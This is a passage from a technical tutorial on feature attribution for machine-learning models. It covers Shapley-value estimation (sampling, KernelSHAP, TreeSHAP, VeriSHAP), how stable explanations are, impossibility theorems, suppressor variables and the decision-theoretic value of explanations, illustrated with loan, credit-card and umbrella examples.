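*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses this method to explain why a bank's forecast changed. The method starts with the inputs from the earlier run and switches them to the new ones in random orders. It needs no knowledge of how the forecasting system works.

Each order requires $d+1$ payoffs, so sampling 1,000 orders of 100 features requires about 100,000 payoffs instead of the roughly 10³⁰ needed for an exact calculation. Sampling also introduces random error. In the loan model with a baseline of zeros, a steady income contributes either 20 or 40 points, depending on the order. These contributions have a standard deviation of 10, so their average over $M$ orders has a standard error of $10/\sqrt M$, which is 1 point for 100 orders and 0.1 points for 10,000.

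*Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) recommends using each sampled order to estimate the values of all the features, which keeps their total exact. In the loan model, any one order gives income and savings either 20 and 30 or 40 and 10, both of which add up to 50. An attribution can therefore have the right total but divide it inaccurately among the features. Two interchangeable features can also get different estimates, because symmetry holds only on average.

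A bound in *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) shows how many orders are enough. If each feature's contributions lie within a range of width $R$, the probability that any of $d$ estimates is wrong by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

$$2d\,e^{-2M\varepsilon^2/R^2}.$$

In the loan model $R$ is 20, so 240 orders give a 95 percent chance that all three estimates are within 2 points of the exact values. With 100 features and the same range, 415 orders would be enough. But the bound is cautious. For a model that outputs probabilities, $R$ could be as large as 2, and estimating the values of 100 features to within 0.01 with the same confidence would take about 166,000 orders. The standard error is usually a more practical guide.

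Sampling more orders doesn't correct errors in the payoffs. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) proves that if each payoff can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, the Shapley values can be wrong by up to a further $2\varepsilon$, because every marginal contribution is a difference between two payoffs. A small or unrepresentative background sample causes such payoff errors.

### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for one number per feature such that adding up the numbers in any coalition comes close to that coalition's payoff:

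$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{S}\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}\Bigl[v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2.$$

The sum covers every coalition except the empty and the full one, and the numbers must add up to the full payoff. With these weights, the best-fitting numbers are exactly the Shapley values.

In the loan model, all six coalitions have the same weight, 1/3. Income's number should be close to 20, the payoff of income alone. It should also be close to 40, because all three numbers must total 50 and the other two should add up to about 10, the payoff of savings and postcode together. The best compromise between 20 and 40 is 30. By the same reasoning, savings get 20, halfway between 10 and 30, and the postcode gets 0.

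When there are many features, the software fits the regression to a sample of coalitions. The sample favours very small and very large coalitions because they have the most weight. With 20 features, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.05, while a coalition of ten has a weight of about one millionth.

KernelSHAP makes no assumption about the model's structure. If the payoffs were additive, any large enough sample of coalitions would give the exact answer. When features interact, no set of numbers fits every coalition, so the result depends on which coalitions the software draws. As with permutation sampling, it also depends on the background rows.

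### TreeSHAP

Decision trees allow an exact shortcut. A tree sends each input down a series of branches to a leaf, which holds the output. For one case and one background row, we can work out which features must be present, and which absent, for a hybrid of the two to reach a given leaf. If a leaf with output $c$ requires $p$ features to be present and $q$ to be absent, each of the $p$ gets

$$c\,\frac{(p-1)!\,q!}{(p+q)!}\quad\text{and each of the } q \text{ gets}\quad -c\,\frac{p!\,(q-1)!}{(p+q)!}.$$

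The loan model is a tree with four leaves:

| Leaf is reached when | Output | Credit to income | Credit to savings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both are present | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| only income is present | 60 | 30 | −30 |
| only savings are present | 50 | −25 | 25 |
| both are absent | 40 | −20 | −20 |
| total | | 30 | 20 |

No branch uses the postcode, so its value is 0 without any calculation. The amount of computation grows with the number of leaves instead of the number of coalitions. For a model with many trees, the software adds the values from each tree, and if there are many background rows, it averages over them.

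TreeSHAP assumes that the model is a tree or a sum of trees. It has no error from sampling orders or coalitions, but its values are exact only for the background rows used, and another sample of rows would give different values.

### Different explanations of the same output

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much these errors matter in practice. They trained five kinds of model, from single decision trees to neural networks, on four datasets. They then explained each test case five times with the same model, drawing a new sample of 100 background rows each time, and compared every pair of runs. These are the results for one neural network, the FT-Transformer, with KernelSHAP and randomly chosen rows:

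| Dataset | Cases | Features | Pairs of runs with different top three | Pairs with different top feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 6% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not given |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 43% |

On Give Me Some Credit, a set of loan records, all five runs agreed on the top feature for only about a third of applicants. KernelSHAP's budget of 1,024 coalitions covers every coalition of ten features, so the disagreement probably came from the background rows.

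Hwang and colleagues also measured the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between attributions and compared it with the distance expected between two randomly generated attributions. In this setting, almost no pair of runs exceeded that threshold. The threshold is lenient because it assumes the same total credit in every dataset, but the distances were in fact small. On Give Me Some Credit, where the output is a probability, attributions from 100 random rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those computed with all the training data. Small errors can still reorder features whose values are close together, which hardly matters to someone reading the numbers but matters a lot if a lender uses the top three features as reasons for refusal.

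In one German Credit case, the model gave an applicant a 94 percent probability of being a bad risk. Two of the runs had no top-three features in common.

| Feature | Median value | Range over five runs | Runs in which it was in the top three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 3 |
| checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 3 |
| amount of credit | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 3 |
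| credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 |
| length of loan | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 |
| existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 1 |

This case is extreme. For the median German Credit applicant, three features were in the top three in at least four runs out of five. But the extreme case does show that a confident prediction can have an unstable explanation. On Give Me Some Credit, several kinds of model had explanations at least as unstable for confident predictions as for uncertain ones.

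Increasing the background sample from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced the share of pairs with different top three features on Give Me Some Credit from 49 to 19 percent. On German Credit, 9 to 13 percent of pairs still differed for the neural networks even with all 790 training rows as the background, because KernelSHAP sampled only 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions.

Replacing the random rows with 100 representative points chosen by k-means clustering made the runs agree much more closely. But on Give Me Some Credit, the k-means results were three to eight times further from the full-data attributions than the random-row results were. For the decision tree, 89 percent of the k-means results had a different top three features from the full-data attribution, compared with 6 percent for random rows. Agreement between runs is therefore a poor test of accuracy when every run uses nearly the same distorted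 background.

### Provable bounds for neural networks

Boetius and colleagues instead compute limits within which the exact value must lie. Their program, VeriSHAP, starts with all the coalitions in one group. It passes ranges of possible values through the network's layers to find a lower and an upper limit on the payoffs in the group, which together limit each feature's marginal contributions. It then splits groups in two, separating coalitions that include some other feature from those that don't, and repeats the calculation until the limits are close enough.

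In the loan model, income's contributions are all between 20 and 40, so its Shapley value must be too. Splitting the coalitions by whether they include savings gives two groups, each with a total weight of 1/2. The contribution is always 20 in one group and always 40 in the other, so the value is exactly 30 and there is no need to split on the postcode. Skipping unnecessary splits makes the method practical for some networks with far too many coalitions to list.

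Boetius and colleagues tested it with 100 background rows and a limit of ten minutes per case. Median times for some of the datasets were:

| Dataset | Features | Neurons in each hidden layer | Within 10% of the output | Exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mushroom | 22 | 8 | 17 s | 25 s |
| Default | 23 | 64, 64, 64 | 127 s | 133 s |
| Auto | 25 | 32, 32 | 81 s | 316 s |
| BreastCancer | 30 | 32, 32 | 49 s | not reached |
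| Sonar | 60 | 32, 32 | 13 s | not reached |

The existing program for exact values, which lists every coalition, ran out of memory above 20 features. VeriSHAP failed to reach even the 10 percent bounds on three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features. Those bounds are also quite wide for ranking features. If 60 features shared the whole output equally, each would get less than 2 percent of it, so bounds of plus or minus 10 percent would leave most of the ranking undetermined.

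The difficulty of computing exact values depends less on the number of neurons than on how complicated a function the network has learned. On the mushroom data, Boetius and colleagues computed exact values for one case and a single baseline, using networks with up to 32,768 neurons in one hidden layer. The time grew in proportion to the size of the network. They also computed exact values for an image network's output on a handwritten digit, divided into 64 patches, in 34 seconds, although there are more than 10¹⁹ coalitions. The baseline was all zeros, and many coalitions had the same payoff. These networks are all very small by current standards.

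Exact values are also useful for testing estimators. LeverageSHAP, a newer method that chooses its coalitions more carefully, was more accurate than KernelSHAP. TreeMSR, another recent estimator, did well on some datasets and badly on others. Like TreeSHAP's values, the bounds hold only for the chosen background rows, so they would not have prevented the disagreements that Hwang and colleagues found on Give Me Some Credit.

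### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods often disagree even when each is stable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a study by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between six methods was below 0.5. It suggests checking four things in order:

1. Do the methods explain the same output, with the same definition of a feature?
2. Do they use the same baseline and the same definition of absence?
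3. How far is each result from one computed with a larger sample?
4. If all of that matches, does the disagreement remain?

Many disagreements end at the second step. When income and postcode always went together, the marginal definition gave income 17.5 points and the conditional definition gave it 8.33. Their average, 12.9, doesn't measure income's influence under either definition.

Merging can still help when the methods are meant to measure the same thing. Suppose the right value is 30 and two methods give 40 and 50. Their squared errors are 100 and 400, an average of 250. The merged value of 45 has a squared error of 225, which is better than that average but worse than the first method alone. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that, on quality measures based on squared error,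 a weighted average of attributions never scores worse than the same weighted average of the methods' scores, and that the improvement is larger when the methods differ more.

To do better than the best single method, they choose the weights separately for each case. They make 50 small changes to the input and find the weights that make the merged attribution predict the changes in output best, vary least, or do well on both measures. They tested this on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, with five networks per test and seven attribution methods.

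On all five networks, simple averaging predicted changes in output less accurately than the best individual method, though sometimes only slightly, while averaging with optimised weights was more accurate than any individual method. For ResNet18, the errors on 200 new changes were 2.93 for the simple average, 2.92 for the best individual method and 2.60 for the average with optimised weights.

Optimising for stability alone is riskier, because an attribution that hardly depends on the model can be very stable. The most stable single method on three of the five networks was guided backpropagation, which traces an output back through the network with modified rules. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists it as failing the basic check that an attribution should change when the model's learned weights are replaced with random ones. Decker and colleagues acknowledge that a weakness shared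 by all the methods would also affect the merged result, and they recommend using a diverse set of methods.

### A checking routine

Before relying on an attribution, an analyst can check it as follows.

1. Compute it at least five times, each time with a new random seed and a new background sample. Changing only one of these at a time shows which causes more variation, provided the seed setting works. Hwang and colleagues found that KernelSHAP's seed for sampling coalitions had no effect in their experiments.
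2. Give each value an interval. For five runs, a 95 percent interval for the average is the mean plus or minus 2.78 standard deviations divided by $\sqrt5$, assuming roughly normal errors.
3. Count how often each feature is among the top three, or however many the reader will see. Hwang and colleagues suggest four runs out of five as an illustrative standard.
4. Recompute a few cases with a much larger background sample, to catch methods that are consistent but wrong.

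To test whether one feature ranks above another, the analyst should take the difference between their values within each run, because the errors in the two estimates are often linked by the requirement that all the values add up to a fixed total. In the loan model, a single order puts income either 10 points below savings or 30 above, so the difference has a standard deviation of 20. Treating the two errors as independent would give 14 and make the ranking look more certain than it is.

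If the top features change between runs, the analyst can use more background rows or coalitions, or report the features as tied. Fixing the seed makes the result reproducible but no more accurate. If the explanation is supposed to hold for the next version of the model, the analyst should also check whether it changes when the model is retrained. On the two smaller datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than new background samples did.

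Someone else can repeat the work only if they know the choices behind it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a checklist of ten items, and fills it in for a hypothetical credit model:

| What to record | Example |
| --- | --- |
| model and output | boosted decision trees; probability of default |
| features and any grouping | 14 columns of the credit data |
| baseline or reference distribution | 1,000 rows from the training distribution |
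| definition of absence | marginal |
| sampling method or path | TreeSHAP |
| axioms satisfied | efficiency, symmetry, null player, additivity and others |
| sample sizes, seeds and uncertainty | exact computation, no sampling error |
| check with randomised model or data | attributions change when the weights are random |
| test of accuracy or stability | error of 0.012 in predicting the effect of small random changes |
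| known problems | income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

If the 1,000 rows are a sample from a larger training set, the analyst should also record in the seventh entry how the sample was drawn and how much the values change with a different sample.

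## What an attribution implies about the model's behaviour

An attribution can be exactly right and still lead someone to a false conclusion about what the model would do. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant with $x$ credit cards

$$f(x)=4x-x^2$$

points. The baseline is an applicant with no cards, who gets 0 points. Because there is only one feature, any rule that satisfies efficiency gives it the whole difference between the two outputs, and there is nothing to estimate.

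| Cards | Points | Attribution | Slope of the curve | Effect of one more card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | −2 | −3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −5 |

An applicant with three cards would lose 3 points by getting a fourth, but she may get one if she takes her attribution of +3 to mean that more cards earn more points. An applicant with four cards would gain 3 points by giving one up and lose 5 by getting another, but his attribution of 0 may lead him to conclude that the model ignores cards. Applicants with one card and with three get the same attribution, although they should do opposite things to raise their scores.

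The attribution of 3 is the correct difference in points between having three cards and having none. Dividing it by the three cards gives the average slope between the baseline and the applicant, 1 point per card. An applicant considering a fourth card needs to know the slope at three cards, which this average doesn't determine.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that this problem affects a large family of methods. The theorems apply to any method that satisfies two conditions:

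- Completeness, which is another name for efficiency: the attributions add up to the gap between the output and the baseline or average output.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution is the one it would get from its own function alone.

Shapley values with a baseline or marginal payoff satisfy both conditions, and so do integrated gradients. Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks that multiplies a feature's distance from the baseline by the average slope of the output along a straight line from the baseline to the case.

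The theorems also assume that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions, whose graphs consist of straight segments. Most neural networks meet this condition. For example, a network can build such functions from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a hypothesis test. The user sees the attributions and chooses between two claims about what happens to the output when one feature moves a short distance from its current value. Someone giving advice wants to know whether the output rises or falls, while someone looking for a spurious feature, such as a watermark in a photograph, wants to know whether it stays constant or varies. The test can be any rule that turns attributions into a probability of rejecting the first claim.

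A test's specificity is the probability that it keeps the first claim when that claim is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the claim when it is false. A perfect test scores 1 on both. A user who ignores the attributions and rejects the claim 30 percent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The theorem states that, for any complete and linear method and any test,

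$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

where both rates are the ones the test can guarantee for every model in the class. No test can therefore guarantee better results than guessing.

The main step of the proof is to build models with any chosen behaviour near the case and any chosen attribution. Here are four piecewise linear models, again with one feature, a baseline of 0 and a case at $x=3$:

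| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 3 | Attribution | Behaviour near 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x$ | 0 | 3 | 3 | rises |
| $\min(1.5x,\,3)$ | 0 | 3 | 3 | flat |
| $\min(3x,\,9-2x)$ | 0 | 3 | 3 | falls |
| $\max(x,\,4-x)$ | 4 | 3 | −1 | rises |

The top three models have the same attribution but behave differently near the case, and the first and last behave identically near the case but have attributions of opposite sign. If a test for flatness based on the attribution rejects flatness with probability $p$ when the attribution is 3, it is right about the rising model with probability $p$ and about the flat one with probability $1-p$, and these add up to 1.

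Linearity extends this to any number of features, because adding functions of other features doesn't change this feature's attribution. If the attribution compares the case with a whole reference distribution, we can change the function far from the case until its average output gives the attribution we want.

### Does this happen with real models?

A defender of attributions can reply that the theorem is about worst cases, and that trained models may behave better than functions built for a proof. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) say the result follows from very general assumptions. They also prove a more reassuring result for smooth models that are nearly linear. If a method is complete and linear, and assigns zero to features the model ignores, its attributions are close to the slope times the distance from the baseline.

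The proviso matters in the credit card example, where the slope at three cards is −2 and the distance from the baseline is 3. Multiplying them gives −6, but the actual attribution is +3, and the curve's bend accounts for the difference of 9. Taimeskhanov and Garreau don't defend the usual axioms either. They consider completeness too restrictive and build their own framework on linearity.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested the theorem on neural networks that they trained to high accuracy on real data. On a dataset of wines, they tested whether SHAP and integrated gradients could identify the features that raise the predicted quality. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they tested whether the methods could detect if a network responded to a feature at all. In both tasks, the methods' sensitivity and specificity were close to what random guessing would give. Some tests were right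 more than half of the time, but only because one answer was more common. If the output rises with a feature in 80 percent of cases, always answering "rises" will be right 80 percent of the time.

Explanations of credit decisions also often fail to show refused applicants what they could change to get approved. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) calls a feature responsive if a person could get approved by changing it alone, within realistic limits. On a set of home-equity credit applications, 92.7 percent of LIME explanations and 77.3 percent of SHAP explanations included no responsive features. Some of these failures were unavoidable, since under one of the models only 41 percent of refused applicants had such a feature. But LIME and SHAP did not score responsive features higher than others, and they also highlighted features for applicants whom no realistic change could have helped.

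Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, studied spurious features by training networks on three versions of a collection of 9,600 cat and dog photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. They measured performance by the probability that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. For networks trained on the first version, this probability fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common on both animals, so these networks had learned to rely on the watermark. For networks trained on the second version, it was 0.89 in both tests.

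Five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, highlighted the watermark for all the networks, even those trained on pictures without it. Whether the test picture had a watermark accounted for more than 45 percent of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, compared with at most 3 percent for whether the watermark had been a clue to the animal during training. The attribution maps also resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network.

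These results cast doubt on a well-known success from 2019, in which layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The watermark was a clue in that case, but Clark and colleagues found that the method highlights watermarks even when they aren't clues. The highlighting may still reflect how the network responds, since networks that had never seen a watermark did slightly worse on pictures that had one, so the watermark evidently affected their outputs. But an auditor can't tell from the highlighting whether a network has learned a shortcut.

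### Asking the model directly

The applicant with three cards can get her answer by running the model once with four. The theorems allow this, because they restrict only what a user can infer from the attributions. An auditor can likewise add the watermark to pictures without it and see whether the network becomes more confident that they show dogs.

If the user cares about a range of changes to a feature, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest trying many values at random and checking whether the output changes. The test never gives a false positive, since changing a feature can't affect a model that ignores it. How often it finds a real effect depends on the size of the effect, how steeply the model's output can change and how many values the user tries. If each try has a 1 percent chance of revealing the effect, 300 tries will reveal it 95 percent of the time. *Feature Responsiveness Scores*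 applies the same idea to credit, scoring each feature by trying changes a person could realistically make to it. Every feature in its explanations was responsive, as expected, since the method tests for responsiveness.

Direct querying works less well when the user doesn't know what to ask. Features can also change together, and there may be too many combinations to try. The user might still use an attribution to choose what to test, as long as they then test it directly.

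The other way to avoid the theorems is to restrict the class of models. If a model is linear, a positive attribution for a feature above its average means that the output rises with the feature everywhere. A weaker inference holds for any model in which the output never falls as the feature rises, or never rises, as long as the comparison is with a single baseline. A positive attribution for a feature above its baseline value then means that the output rises with the feature somewhere between the two values. The output may still be flat near the case being explained, as $\min(1.5x,3)$ is when $x$ is above 2.

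If a model is additive, meaning its features don't interact, plotting a feature's SHAP values over many cases recovers the shape of that feature's curve but not its height. Comparing the attributions at 3 and 4 cards shows whether the credit card curve rises or falls between them, which a single attribution of 3 can't show. Jessica Hullman points out, in a blog post about a talk by the machine-learning theorist Ulrike von Luxburg, that additive models are already easy to read, so SHAP's proven accuracy applies to the models that people least need it to explain. An extended version of SHAP that includes interactions can recover more complicated models exactly, but a network with interactions among many features would need too many terms for anyone to read.

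Defenders can also reply that attributions are meant to account for a gap between two outputs, not to describe what happens near the case, and that the applicant with three cards misread hers. This is a sound defence of the numbers, but it does not help someone who uses them to give advice or to look for shortcuts.

### Claims about the model and claims about the world

A model can be accurate and use a patient's age in every prediction even when age is not linked to the disease. A doctor who learns that the model gave weight to age therefore cannot conclude from this alone that such a link exists outside the model.

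A good model may use some features only to correct for variation in others. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that affects blood pressure and is equally common at all ages. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a model needs the patient's age to tell whether a reading is abnormal. Age is then a suppressor variable, a feature that carries no information about the outcome by itself but improves predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another feature.

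Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use a two-variable version. Let $z$ be 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, and let $x_2$ be 1 for old patients and −1 for young ones, independently of illness and with all combinations equally common. The blood pressure reading, on a suitable scale, is $x_1=z+x_2$. The model

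$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1-x_2$$

equals $z$, so it is always right. Blood pressure alone gives the right answer in 75 percent of cases, if we guess when the reading is 0. Age alone is no better than guessing.

| Patient | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Marginal credit: pressure, age | Conditional credit: pressure, age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ill, old | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| ill, young | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
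| healthy, old | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0, −1 | −1/2, −1/2 |
| healthy, young | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2, 1 | −1, 0 |

For the ill young patient, the marginal definition gives all the credit to age. A doctor might take this to mean that young people are more likely to have the disease, which is false. The conditional definition still gives age half the credit, because age determines the diagnosis once we know the reading is 0.

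The credit for age is correct as a claim about the model. If someone changes the young patient's recorded age to "old" and leaves the reading alone, the output drops from 1 to −1. If the patient really grew old, the reading would rise too and the output would stay the same. Haufe and colleagues describe such a model as invariant to the suppressor, but this is true only when the reading changes along with age.

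Someone checking a hiring model for discrimination may find a large attribution for sex. This may mean that the model favours one sex, or that it uses sex to correct for a bias in another feature, such as a test on which men and women of equal ability get different scores. The attribution alone doesn't show which. It also doesn't show that changing a feature would change the real outcome as well as the model's output. If a model predicts a disease from a symptom, treating the symptom may lower the predicted probability of disease without affecting the disease.

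Choosing a simpler model doesn't solve the problem, since this one is already about as simple as a model can be. A common check on attributions, which is to remove a highly ranked feature and measure whether accuracy falls, doesn't reveal the problem either. Removing age lowers accuracy from 100 to 75 percent, so the attribution to age passes the check.

Haufe and colleagues want attribution methods to satisfy the statistical association property, under which a feature may get a non-zero value only if it is associated with the outcome. One method that does this here reports the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which is 1 for blood pressure and 0 for age. This suits a researcher looking for signs of the disease but would mislead an engineer who wants to know which inputs the model needs.

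The property is also too strict when features interact. In the product model from an earlier section, the outcome is the product of two features, and neither feature on its own is associated with the outcome, so a method with this property would give both features zero attribution. Wilming and colleagues leave interactions to future work and acknowledge that researchers still need a clear definition of importance for complicated cases.

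### Tests with known answers

With real data, nobody knows which attributions are right, so researchers build artificial datasets in which they decide what each feature does. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that various methods could not reject suppressors even in a simple linear task. The paper notes that the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields. It recommends simulations that resemble the data in question.

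*XAI-TRIS* (2023) extends the approach to images with non-linear patterns and adds suppressors through different kinds of background noise. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses this benchmark to test PatternLocal. The method takes a linear approximation of the model around one case, from a method such as LIME or KernelSHAP, and converts its weights into something like the covariances above. PatternLocal consistently did better than other methods and gave less credit to irrelevant features. The benchmark counts suppressors as irrelevant, so this result matters most to people who want to learn about the outcome.

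In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) studied weather-like data and took the correct answers from physics. They trained a small neural network to imitate the Lorenz-63 system, three equations from 1963 that describe a simplified form of convection. The system's state traces a path with two lobes. Small differences grow quickly in the corridor between the lobes and slowly within them. The network's short-range forecasts accounted for 99.99 percent of the variation in the true states.

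Because Higgs and colleagues had the equations, they could calculate how the true forecast responds to each variable without using the network. They prepared a separate reference for each of three families of methods:

| Family | Reference calculated from the equations |
| --- | --- |
| gradients | slope at the current state |
| methods with a built-in baseline, such as layer-wise relevance propagation | slope at the current state, times the state |
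| methods with a chosen baseline, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values | average slope on the way from the baseline, times the distance |

Higgs and colleagues compared two families of attribution methods and found that methods agreed best with their own family's reference. The signs of the effects matched that reference 90 to 100 percent of the time and matched the other family's reference 65 to 76 percent of the time. Effect sizes correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the methods' own reference (leaving out one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation) and at 0.19 to 0.33 with the other.

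The signed scores from gradients had almost no correlation with those from methods with a built-in baseline (between −0.08 and 0.02). A user who read the baseline methods' scores as the direction of the model's local response would have learned almost nothing about that direction, much as the impossibility theorems suggest. This is partly due to arithmetic, since multiplying a slope by a value that is negative about as often as it is positive makes the sign of the product a poor guide to the sign of the slope.

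The network also forecast best where it had learned the physics least well. For six of the seven methods, attributions agreed better with the matching reference where the system stretches small differences strongly in one direction, as in the corridor, but forecast errors were somewhat larger there. Higgs and colleagues explain that errors grow slowly within the lobes, so a network can forecast well there with the wrong slopes. A gradient is the network's exact slope, so any disagreement with the equations comes from what the network learned, not from the method. A scientist who trusts an attribution because the model is accurate could therefore report a relationship that exists only in the model.

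### Inferences that hold

Completeness determines the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is split among the features. If an applicant scores above the baseline, at least one feature must have a positive attribution.

A non-zero Shapley value also guarantees that the feature changes the payoff of at least one coalition, because an average of zeros is zero. What this implies about the model depends on how the payoff function treats absent features:

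| Payoff function | What a non-zero value shows | Does the model use the feature? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| baseline or marginal | changing the feature alone changes the output for some input in the calculation | yes |
| conditional | the feature adds information about the output to some set of other features | not necessarily |
| causal | setting the feature in the world would change the expected output, perhaps through other features | not necessarily |
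| outputs of models retrained on each set of features | the feature matters to some of the retrained models | not necessarily |
| guarantee of the output, checked on all possible inputs | the feature helps to guarantee the output | yes |

These inferences require exact values, so an estimate supports them only if it is further from zero than its likely error. Even a "yes" in the table means only that the model uses the feature for some inputs. Those inputs may combine feature values that no real applicant has, or may be very different from the case being explained.

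With a single baseline, an attribution of 30 means that switching the feature from its baseline value to its actual one adds at least 30 points to the score of some hybrid applicant, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. In the loan model from the first section, a steady income adds 40 points for an applicant with savings.

We can conclude much less from an attribution of zero than from a nonzero one, because a feature that the model uses can also receive zero. The feature may have the same value in the case being explained as in the baseline, or its effects may cancel between coalitions. The output may also have risen and then fallen back to where it started, as it did for the applicant with four cards.

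## Testing whether attributions help people decide

An attribution might help someone make better decisions even if it supports few firm conclusions about the model, just as clouds help people decide whether to carry an umbrella even though they don't guarantee rain. Decision theory has a standard measure of how much a piece of information improves decisions, and researchers have recently applied it to explanations.

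### The value of information

Suppose a commuter loses 100 points for getting caught in the rain without an umbrella, loses 50 for carrying one on a dry day, and otherwise loses nothing. It rains on 30 percent of days. A commuter who knows only this should leave the umbrella at home, for an average payoff of −30, because carrying it every day would average −35.

Clouds appear on 90 percent of rainy mornings and 30 percent of dry ones. Over 100 typical days, a commuter who looks at the sky can expect the following:

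| Sky | Rainy days | Dry days | Chance of rain | Better choice | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cloudy | 27 | 21 | 56% | umbrella | 21 × 50 = 1,050 |
| clear | 3 | 49 | 6% | no umbrella | 3 × 100 = 300 |

The losses add up to 1,350, so the average payoff is −13.5 per day. Looking at the sky raises the average from −30 to −13.5, so the signal is worth 16.5 points.

In general, the best average payoff with a signal $Z$ is

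$$R(Z)=\sum_z P(z)\,\max_a\sum_y P(y\mid z)\,u(a,y),$$

where $z$ runs over the possible signals, $a$ over the actions and $y$ over the outcomes, and $u$ is the utility. The value of information is $R(Z)-R(\emptyset)$, where $R(\emptyset)$ is the best average payoff without the signal. It is never negative for an ideal reasoner, who can always ignore the signal. Unlike the score behind Watson's rational Shapley values, it averages over all the possible signals before one arrives.

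Information has value only if it can change a decision. The commuter should carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is above one in three, so a hint that raises the chance from 30 to 32 percent has no value, even though its weight of evidence is positive. A neighbour's report that the sky is cloudy also has no value to a commuter who has just looked outside, because it repeats what the commuter already knows.

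### Three values of an explanation

An attribution has much in common with the neighbour's report. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider a person who can see a case's features and the model's prediction. They prove that an explanation computed from these adds nothing for an ideal reasoner:

$$R(\text{features, prediction, explanation})=R(\text{features, prediction}).$$

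The explanation is a fixed function of the features and the prediction, so receiving it doesn't change the probability of any outcome. If the person can see all the model's inputs, the prediction doesn't change these probabilities either.

The ideal reasoner in this proof knows how every combination of features relates to the outcome. Real people don't, which is why they use models. An explanation can therefore help only by making up for some shortcoming in its reader, who may overlook a feature, misjudge its importance, or believe the right things and still choose badly. (The proof does not cover readers who can't see some of the model's inputs, since an attribution may give them new information.)

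Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose measuring three values. Suppose an app forecasts rain from the clouds, and a commuter who only half trusts it carries an umbrella on half of all cloudy days and never on clear ones. The commuter's average payoff is −21.75. The app then starts to show how much the clouds contributed to each forecast, and the commuter carries the umbrella on three-quarters of cloudy days. The average payoff rises to −17.6.

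| Value | What it compares | In this example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| theoretic | an ideal reasoner with the features and one without them | −13.5 − (−30) = 16.5 |
| human-complementary | an ideal reasoner with the features and one who knows only the person's decisions | −13.5 − (−21.75) = 8.25 |
| behavioural | the person's actual results with and without the explanation | −17.6 − (−21.75) ≈ 4.1 |

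The theoretic value measures how much room for improvement the task offers. It doesn't depend on the explanation, so researchers can calculate it before designing one. The human-complementary value is the part of the theoretic value that the person's decisions don't already reflect. Researchers measure the behavioural value by running an experiment in which they give the explanation to a random half of the participants.

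The human-complementary value can understate how much people who use information badly could gain. A commuter who carries an umbrella only on clear days averages −51.5. An ideal reasoner who saw these decisions could do the opposite every day and average −13.5, so the human-complementary value is zero, even though this commuter could gain 38 points. A gain of that size would also exceed the theoretic value. Guo, Ustun and Hullman regard such results as a sign of a badly designed task, because the participants would have done better using only the base rate.

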